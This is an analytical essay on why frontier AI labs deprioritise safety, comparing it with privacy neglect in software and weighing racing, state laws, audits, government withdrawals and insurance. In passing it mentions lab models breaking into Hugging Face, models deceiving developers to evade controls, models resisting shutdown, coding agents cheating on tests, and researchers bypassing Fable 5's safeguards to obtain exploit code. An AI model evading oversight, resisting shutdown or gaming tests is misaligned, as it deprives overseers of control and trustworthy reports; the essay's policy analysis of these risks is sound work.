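Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases can therefore show how standards slip, but not how often this ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. If these dynamics are common, many organisations must have them without ever suffering a catastrophe.

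The researchers propose a test to tell normalisation from learning. Changes to labs' frameworks should follow new information about safety if the labs are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time if standards are slipping. The record so far is mixed, and a handful of changes at two companies can't settle the matter. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals and Anthropic's 2026 revision both refer to competition and loosen earlier commitments. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI responded to new safety information with stricter security and monitoring.

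### Racing for £2

Competition could also push labs to take risks even if their standards never slipped. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

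The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

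Under these payoffs, both players would do better if they could trust each other to stay Safe, but each can gain by breaking that trust. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and get 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27 each. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other always chooses Safe, the one who chose Unsafe will win with a setback risk of less than 7% and can expect about 103 units, and the other gets fewer than 9.

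The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people, who chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

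The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses and is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but this link was barely significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

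The rival's choice was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In one of the simpler models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A different type of model, which the researchers had planned in advance, showed a weaker link that was not quite statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports imitation more than fear of falling behind, but it isn't conclusive evidence for either.

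Every participant had a rival, and the unsafe option paid more in each round even without the prize, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm billions of people who had no say. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives with lawyers, shareholders and months to decide.

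### Does racing explain what the labs do?

Labs pay attention to what their rivals release. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the clause on rivals OpenAI added to its framework in 2025, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is the same kind of response as choosing Unsafe after the other player has, although OpenAI attached conditions to it. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

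Unlike the participants in the experiment, the labs can talk to each other. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult. Felstead identifies competition law as an obstacle. It restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and fear of an investigation may deter labs from working together even if an agreement would turn out to be lawful.

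Racing can't explain everything. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 while Anthropic, as far as the public knew, continued. Slipping standards or simple oversight also explain better than racing why OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, since using them would probably have taken little time.

Neither explanation is unique to AI. Software companies also hurry to beat competitors and learn the wrong lesson from launches that went well. If these pressures are the main causes, privacy and AI safety are deprioritised for similar reasons, but the label "non-functional" has little to do with it. However, an AI lab may also race because it believes that staying ahead of a less careful rival makes the world safer. This motive has no equivalent in privacy, since no company collects extra personal data to protect people from a competitor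 that would collect even more.

### Where privacy is a poor guide

Software companies erode users' privacy through many small choices. One developer leaves a log running, another adds an advertising library, and a third forgets the backups when deleting user data. Most managers never hear about these choices. A frontier lab releases only a few major models a year, and its top executives usually decide when. This makes it easier to identify who was responsible for a decision and to change it, but a single bad decision can do far more damage.

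The contrast is weaker for work done before a release. Anthropic's filter failure came from a wrong label, the kind of small error that privacy engineers would recognise. Training a model also involves more tasks and rewards than executives can inspect. A lab can therefore take its release decisions seriously and still let small mistakes in earlier work make a model less safe.

Safety also overlaps with usefulness much more than privacy does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an aligned AI system as one that acts as its users or designers intend, which is also what customers want. A coding agent that cheats on its tests or ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a possible danger, so the same training can improve both safety and sales. By contrast, the messaging app that kept everyone's locations still worked well for its users.

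Safety overlaps only partly with what customers want, and the part outside that overlap is closer to privacy. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is doing exactly what that user intends, so preventing misuse makes the model less useful to some people. Customers also reward only the good behaviour they can see, so a model that behaves well in ordinary work but would resist being shut down won't lose sales for it.

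Users notice many safeguards because the model refuses a request or a filter interrupts their work. These interruptions can cost sales, which gave Anthropic a reason to reduce them before it went public. Limits on how customers may use a model can also be costly. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026.

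Visible safeguards can also attract customers. A bank might pay more for an agent that criminals can't trick into transferring money, just as a hospital might choose a supplier with good privacy. But customers rarely see evaluations or the monitoring of internal models. A lab that responds only to the market would probably do too much of the safety work that reassures customers and too little of the rest.

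The most important difference may be that a large enough AI disaster could leave people unable to recover or even to work out what had gone wrong. A leaked medical record can't be taken back, and the damage to the patient may last a lifetime, but the company can repair its software, regulators can fine it, and other companies can learn from the case. Investigators were able to explain the disasters that Barkett and colleagues describe, and those disasters led to reforms. Releasing a product and fixing problems as they appear is reasonable only if someone can still fix the first serious problem after it happens.

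### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some labs argue that they can't make advanced AI safe without building it. If they are right, progress on capability makes progress on safety possible, even though the two also compete for time and money. Privacy has no real equivalent, because a team can learn how to delete the personal data it has without collecting more.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view before arguing against it. Researchers may have to study powerful models directly, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful models could also do some of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to align stronger systems.

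Their reply uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely at a given time with the level it has actually reached. Development is safe as long as the level reached stays below the safe level, which safety research raises. Evaluations show the developer when it is about to exceed the safe level, but this knowledge is of little use unless the developer can stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it reduces the value of much of the research that is supposed to make the race safe.

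Speed also leaves less time to research each generation of models. If a lab would normally take 12 months to reach the next level of capability and racing cuts this to six, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more dangerous one replaces it. They could make up for this with twice as many people and twice as much computing power, but a race draws both towards building the next model. Some protections, such as laws and agreements between countries, also take time to put in place, however capable the models are.

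Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about races between countries, but their reasoning also applies to companies. It is a good argument against moving fast but a weaker one against having a frontier model at all, because a lab could build one, study it for a year without selling it, and only then train its successor. A supporter of racing might answer that capable models will speed up safety research so much that a shorter period is enough. That may be true, but the same models would also speed up work on their successors, and the lab would have to risk building the models before it knew whether they sped up safety research enough.

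The argument for frontier research therefore justifies capability work only for a lab that is willing and able to stop. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks. It gives little evidence about a year-long pause, during which the company could lose its lead.

### The five causes compared

| Cause | Evidence on privacy | Evidence on frontier AI | Verdict |
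|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody states a clear requirement | 7 of 10 developers said someone would first have to define the access rules in a sample requirement | 9 of 12 safety policies had thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the required safeguards are often vague | Holds in part |
| The result is hard to check | 5 of 10 privacy experts reported no verification process | Tests can't prove that an ability is absent, and models can often recognise them | Holds, more strongly |
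| It is someone else's job | 17 of 27 designers said privacy was not their responsibility | Labs have safety teams, but at OpenAI the leadership can reject their advice | Fails, though authority is a problem |
| The harm falls on others | Customers suffer most of the harm when a company leaks their data | Labs suffer from moderate incidents but would bear only a fraction of a catastrophe | Holds in part |
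| Deadlines favour visible work | 9 of 20 developers were more concerned with functionality than with privacy | OpenAI fitted GPT-4o's tests into a week but later held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Holds, with exceptions |

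## What has raised the priority of privacy, and would it work for AI safety?

The remedies that governments and companies have tried give us a rough test of the five causes of neglect, and some idea of what might work for AI safety. If a cause is real, removing it should lead to better software. Fines should help if companies neglect privacy because users suffer most of the harm, and clearer instructions should help if developers neglect it because nobody tells them what to build. The test is rough because a remedy can fail for other reasons, for example because the regulator hardly ever imposes the fines.

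### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, allows regulators to fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that misuses data can now lose a lot of money.

Companies quickly changed what visitors could see. Degeling, Utz and colleagues followed 6,579 popular websites across the EU for *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019). Around the time the law took effect, 84.5% had a privacy policy and 62.1% displayed a cookie notice, up from about 46% in January. But many such notices did not meet the law's requirements. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 leading British websites for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). Only 11.8% met minimum conditions drawn from European law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance.

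Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg looked behind the notices in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites, many of which receive visitors' data. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. That reduction had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. We would expect this if companies protect privacy when they fear paying for the harm and relax when they don't. (Some websites may also have dropped harmless services in a panic and brought them back once they understood the law better.)

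Most companies had little reason to expect a fine. By November 2022, regulators had issued at least 1,300 fines, worth over €2 billion in total. That is about 300 a year in a region with more than 20 million businesses, so the average business had roughly a one in 70,000 chance of being fined in a given year. Large technology companies faced a much higher risk, and fines on two of them, Amazon and the owner of Instagram, made up about half of the total value.

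Publicity may worry companies more. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asking what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press, and six said it helped to have a list of other companies' failures ready. One said that even a weak lawsuit could be damaging, because the court might make the company hand over embarrassing internal documents.

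The same fear can discourage good work. One participant's company kept quiet about its responsible AI work, and avoided anything that would make it visible, because journalists might criticise it. These interviews cover what moved companies to act and don't show whether the products improved.

### Why a fine may not reach the developer

A regulator fines the company, often years after a developer wrote the code. In the earlier example, the team chooses privacy only if it bears more than a third of the expected loss. A fine moves some of the loss from users to the company, but the team's share may stay at a tenth because its bonuses and promotions still depend on features. The fine changes the team's choice only if managers pass the pressure on, for instance by rewarding privacy work or refusing to launch without it.

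Some companies meet privacy requirements through paperwork rather than changes to their software. *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, which is based on interviews with 15 developers who build privacy functions, identifies this "symbolic compliance" as one reason software does not do what a company's privacy documents promise. Waldman described the same problem among privacy staff.

Other developers feel the pressure but don't know how to respond. The professionals in the health app experiment worked in Germany, where the GDPR had applied for years, and only about one in seven of their working solutions complied. Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Software Development from a Developers' Perspective*, argue that regulation does not guarantee compliance because developers lack the guidance and technical support to implement the rules. Horstmann,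 Hong and colleagues (2025), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, found major shortcomings in the sources that developers consult.

The GDPR's record supports the idea that companies neglect privacy partly because others bear the harm. It also suggests that making companies bear that harm is not enough when requirements stay vague and nobody checks the result.

Regulators can try to make an individual responsible. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. Under the new order, the company must review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter. He can face personal penalties for a false certificate. This puts pressure on someone who can delay a launch, which is probably more useful than threatening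 the person who writes the code.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them:

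| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
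| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

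All three laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The law firm Davis Polk describes New York's version as an obligation to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, so a lab that publishes a commitment and then ignores it can be fined. But the lab still writes the framework, and none of these duties sets a maximum level of risk for a model or specifies how long a lab must test it.

If these laws had been in force earlier, Google and xAI would have broken them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 weeks before their safety reports. OpenAI could still have fitted GPT-4o's tests into a week, unless its framework had promised longer testing. It could also have stopped testing for persuasion, because a lab may change its framework. The Illinois law requires the lab to publish a material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

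A duty to keep promises can also lead companies to promise less. A lab that commits to three weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it allows only two, but it could defend almost anything if it had committed only to "appropriate" testing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois law encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

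The state laws' penalties are too small to matter much by themselves. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The GDPR's 4% limit would allow a $2 billion fine on the same company. Any effect of the state laws will probably come from publicity, lawyers' caution and the embarrassment of a public violation.

California's law may already have made safety reports more regular, but the evidence is weak. Google and xAI were publishing reports on launch day by November 2025, after the governor signed the law but before it took effect. They could have been preparing for it, or reacting to criticism they received earlier that year.

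### How the laws became lighter

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required developers to meet a standard, although a vague one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and an analysis for the California Assembly calls its successor, SB 53, "very light-touch".

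Legislators then made SB 53 even less demanding. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version that would have required annual audits from 2030. Another bill analysis, from the California Legislature, lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. In New York, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

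California also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Similarly, in Illinois, loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a lab would probably have to report a similar break-in only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, but these definitions would exclude many near misses involving AI.

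But the laws do cover some of what happens before release. Large developers in California must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though the state keeps these summaries confidential. Illinois will require such summaries every quarter. Voluntary frameworks tied to release dates had not covered internal use before release.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate those models, assess serious risks and take steps to reduce them, and report serious incidents. The Act allows the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

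However, the law leaves open how much mitigation is enough. Several frontier labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. They commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and not going ahead with a model that fails them. These are acceptance criteria in the software sense, but each lab chooses its own.

### Can an auditor tell?

Illinois adds a check that the other two states lack. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from developers' self-reporting to independent verification. The check targets one of the five causes, the difficulty of checking the result.

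Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An audit like this might have found that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for a large group of contractors, because people can look up whether the filters were on.

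But a lab can pass the audit with a weak framework, because the auditor assesses whether the lab has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means doing what it said it would do. Suitable auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

An audit can miss a serious privacy failure, as one did at Facebook. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission required the company to have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years up to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed data about many of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

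No lab has yet gone through an Illinois audit, since the requirement starts in 2028, and it may never apply in its present form. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

### Two models withdrawn in June

The federal government has opposed state regulation but intervened far more forcefully itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

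The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the decision.

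The episode shows that an outside authority can stop a lab's most valuable product within days, whatever the lab's managers want. None of the state laws has comparable power. It is less clear whether the intervention made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new filter blocked something people could still get from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, though it also says government researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

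A lab that fears another withdrawal has a reason to work harder on safeguards before launch. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. But the risk of withdrawal can guide a lab's work only if the lab can tell what would trigger one. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards.

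Critics made a similar point more bluntly in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They said the government had created "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and they suspected it was punishing Anthropic because the two had disagreed over military uses of Claude. If labs come to believe this, they will put more effort into staying on good terms with officials but no more into safety. A Harvard Law Review essay also gives reasons to doubt that export-control law fits the case. The category that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

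An executive order of 2 June set up a more regular process, a voluntary review of new frontier models, but its rules are not public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the framework in early August without publishing it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of government by broad executive discretion.

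In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. A lab can't prepare for a secret condition, so the condition may delay a model without making it safer. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials apply the same test to every company.

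### Writing requirements that developers can use

If developers neglect privacy because the requirements are vague, clearer requirements should help. Frank, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Developer Preferences for the Documentation of Privacy Requirements*, asked developers how they wanted these requirements written. The researchers reviewed existing ways of writing requirements, interviewed 21 developers, mainly in Germany, and then surveyed 103.

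Developers preferred checklists because they are short and let people track their progress. They also wanted concrete technical demands, with guidelines and best practices where that wasn't possible. The deletion rule for the location-sharing feature, "within 24 hours, including from copies", is a demand of this kind. According to Frank's master's thesis (2025), which presents the same survey, developers expected such requirements to reduce meetings and rounds of feedback. They also expected them to partly make up for a lack of awareness and experience, except in highly sensitive industries such as finance and healthcare.

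The survey measured preferences and expectations, not whether developers write better software with a checklist. Few researchers have run such tests for any privacy aid. Wijesundara and colleagues found 7,428 publications in their first search of digital libraries, but only 22 met their criteria, which included use of the aid by developers or students. The best evidence for specific requirements is still the indirect comparison between the password experiments and the health app.

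Checklists might help small companies most, because they often can't afford an expert to explain the law each time. Prybylo and colleagues cite a 2014 study that recommended simple, cheap tools such as checklists after finding that smaller companies did less to protect privacy and security.

Labs could write some safety requirements in the same way. A checklist for a new model might include these items:

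- The monitor that reads the model's reasoning is running in every test, including internal ones.
- The misuse filters cover every type of account, including contractors'.
- An outside team has tested the final version for at least three weeks.

The first item could have alerted OpenAI's security team before its models reached Hugging Face, and the second could have caught Anthropic's contractor mistake. Each company already had the safeguard but failed to switch it on. A checklist suits this kind of failure because someone can check definitively whether a safeguard is on.

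The third item is just as easy to tick but less useful, because it shows only that testing took place. If managers judge staff by completed checklists, staff have a reason to run the quickest tests. Labs would still need people who are free to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have proposed a common scale for how serious it is when someone gets round a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much the technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The technique that led to the June withdrawal would presumably score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

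A scale agreed in advance would make it harder for a lab to play down a serious problem just before a launch, and harder for a government to overreact to a minor one. But the companies drafting it would also use it to grade their own failures. The proposal was still a draft when Anthropic described it at the end of June.

### From champions to people who can say no

Companies have tried to solve the ownership problem by supporting privacy champions. Tahaei and colleagues suggest that managers reward champions with money, public credit or a distinctive T-shirt, and give them formal privacy procedures to cite in arguments. The researchers did not compare products made with and without a champion, so we don't know whether champions change the software.

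A champion or an expert would probably have a modest effect, because they can supply knowledge but the product owner still decides what to build first. In the health app experiment, having an expert on call made only a small difference, and Horstmann and colleagues found that the developers who got in touch mostly wanted the expert to confirm that their work complied.

A rule that blocks the product gets more attention. Tahaei and colleagues give an example from outside the company, in the app stores and phone platforms that developers depend on. When a platform classes location as sensitive data, developers must take extra steps to use it. They discuss those steps at length on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, and the researchers think developers learn to take more care.

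App stores require a privacy policy, but an app can meet this requirement without any change to the data it collects. The stores don't tell developers what to put in the policy, so many developers ask one another how to write one. The resulting policies are often hard to read and may leave out essential information.

Privacy reviews inside companies probably fall somewhere in between, like the responsible AI reviews that forced some essential changes but let slower fixes wait. None of the studies described here measures how much user data pre-launch reviews have protected.

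The AI counterpart would be a safety officer or committee that can stop a release. None of the three state laws requires one. Illinois's law comes closest, because auditors must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for complying with it. Latham & Watkins take this to mean auditors will ask whether those people have enough authority and resources. They suggest that labs appoint a chief AI safety officer and write down how staff should escalate serious incidents.

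A job title would satisfy part of that advice without changing any decision. An officer with a formal veto may never use it if the chief executive can dismiss them or if they learn of a problem the day before launch. A useful audit would look for cases where safety staff objected and check what happened next. If they had raised no objections in three years, the auditor would need to find out whether the models were all safe or the staff had given up objecting.

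### Making labs pay for the risk

Liability directly addresses the harm to others. If victims can sue a lab for the damage its model causes, the lab bears more of the expected loss and has more reason to prevent it. But the largest disasters would cost more than a lab could pay, making the lab what lawyers call judgment-proof. Lawsuits also give staff a reason not to put their doubts in writing if a court can order the company to hand over its internal documents, as Wang and colleagues' participant feared.

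Insurance could make a lab pay now for the risk of a future disaster. Suppose a lab's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but in most years the lab pays nothing and may ignore the risk. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If a safeguard costs $30 million and halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $50 million, and the lab saves $20 million in the same year.

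This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard has halved the risk. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the lab saves $30 million by leaving the safeguard out. Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the company has less to lose from an accident when someone else pays for it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025) examines which effect is likely to be larger in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. Trout argues that insurance helps most where companies would otherwise be far too careless and insurers can monitor them. Trout finds plenty of carelessness to correct at frontier labs, which compete for market share, may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and have overconfident founders. They also underinvest in safety research because much of the benefit goes to their competitors.

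Trout doubts that insurers would correct these problems without help from lawmakers, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks. Trout therefore proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want the other developers inspected. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covers only itself.

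Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would have an interest in such a law, although it did not fund the research. The evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. Insurers have sometimes audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In other cases, they have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. If AI insurers did the same, a lab could show a certificate of insurance and be no safer than before.

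Trout also discusses three objections. The first is that nobody knows how to price the risk, because insurers normally rely on past claims and no AI catastrophe has produced any. The second is that the insurance industry could use its political influence to lobby for rules that suit it. The third is that requiring insurance could displace safety regulation if lawmakers came to think that insurers were already dealing with the risk.

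The pricing objection seems the most serious for AI, because an insurer would depend on the same evaluations that labs find hard to interpret. Insurers cover some rare disasters, and the United States has required nuclear power companies to have financial cover for accidents since 1957. But an engineer can inspect a reactor built to a known design, while each new AI model may have abilities that its developer hasn't discovered. The American nuclear scheme also limits how much the industry has to pay. An AI scheme would need a limit too, because no insurer could pay for damage on the scale of the world economy, and the largest losses would still fall on everyone else.
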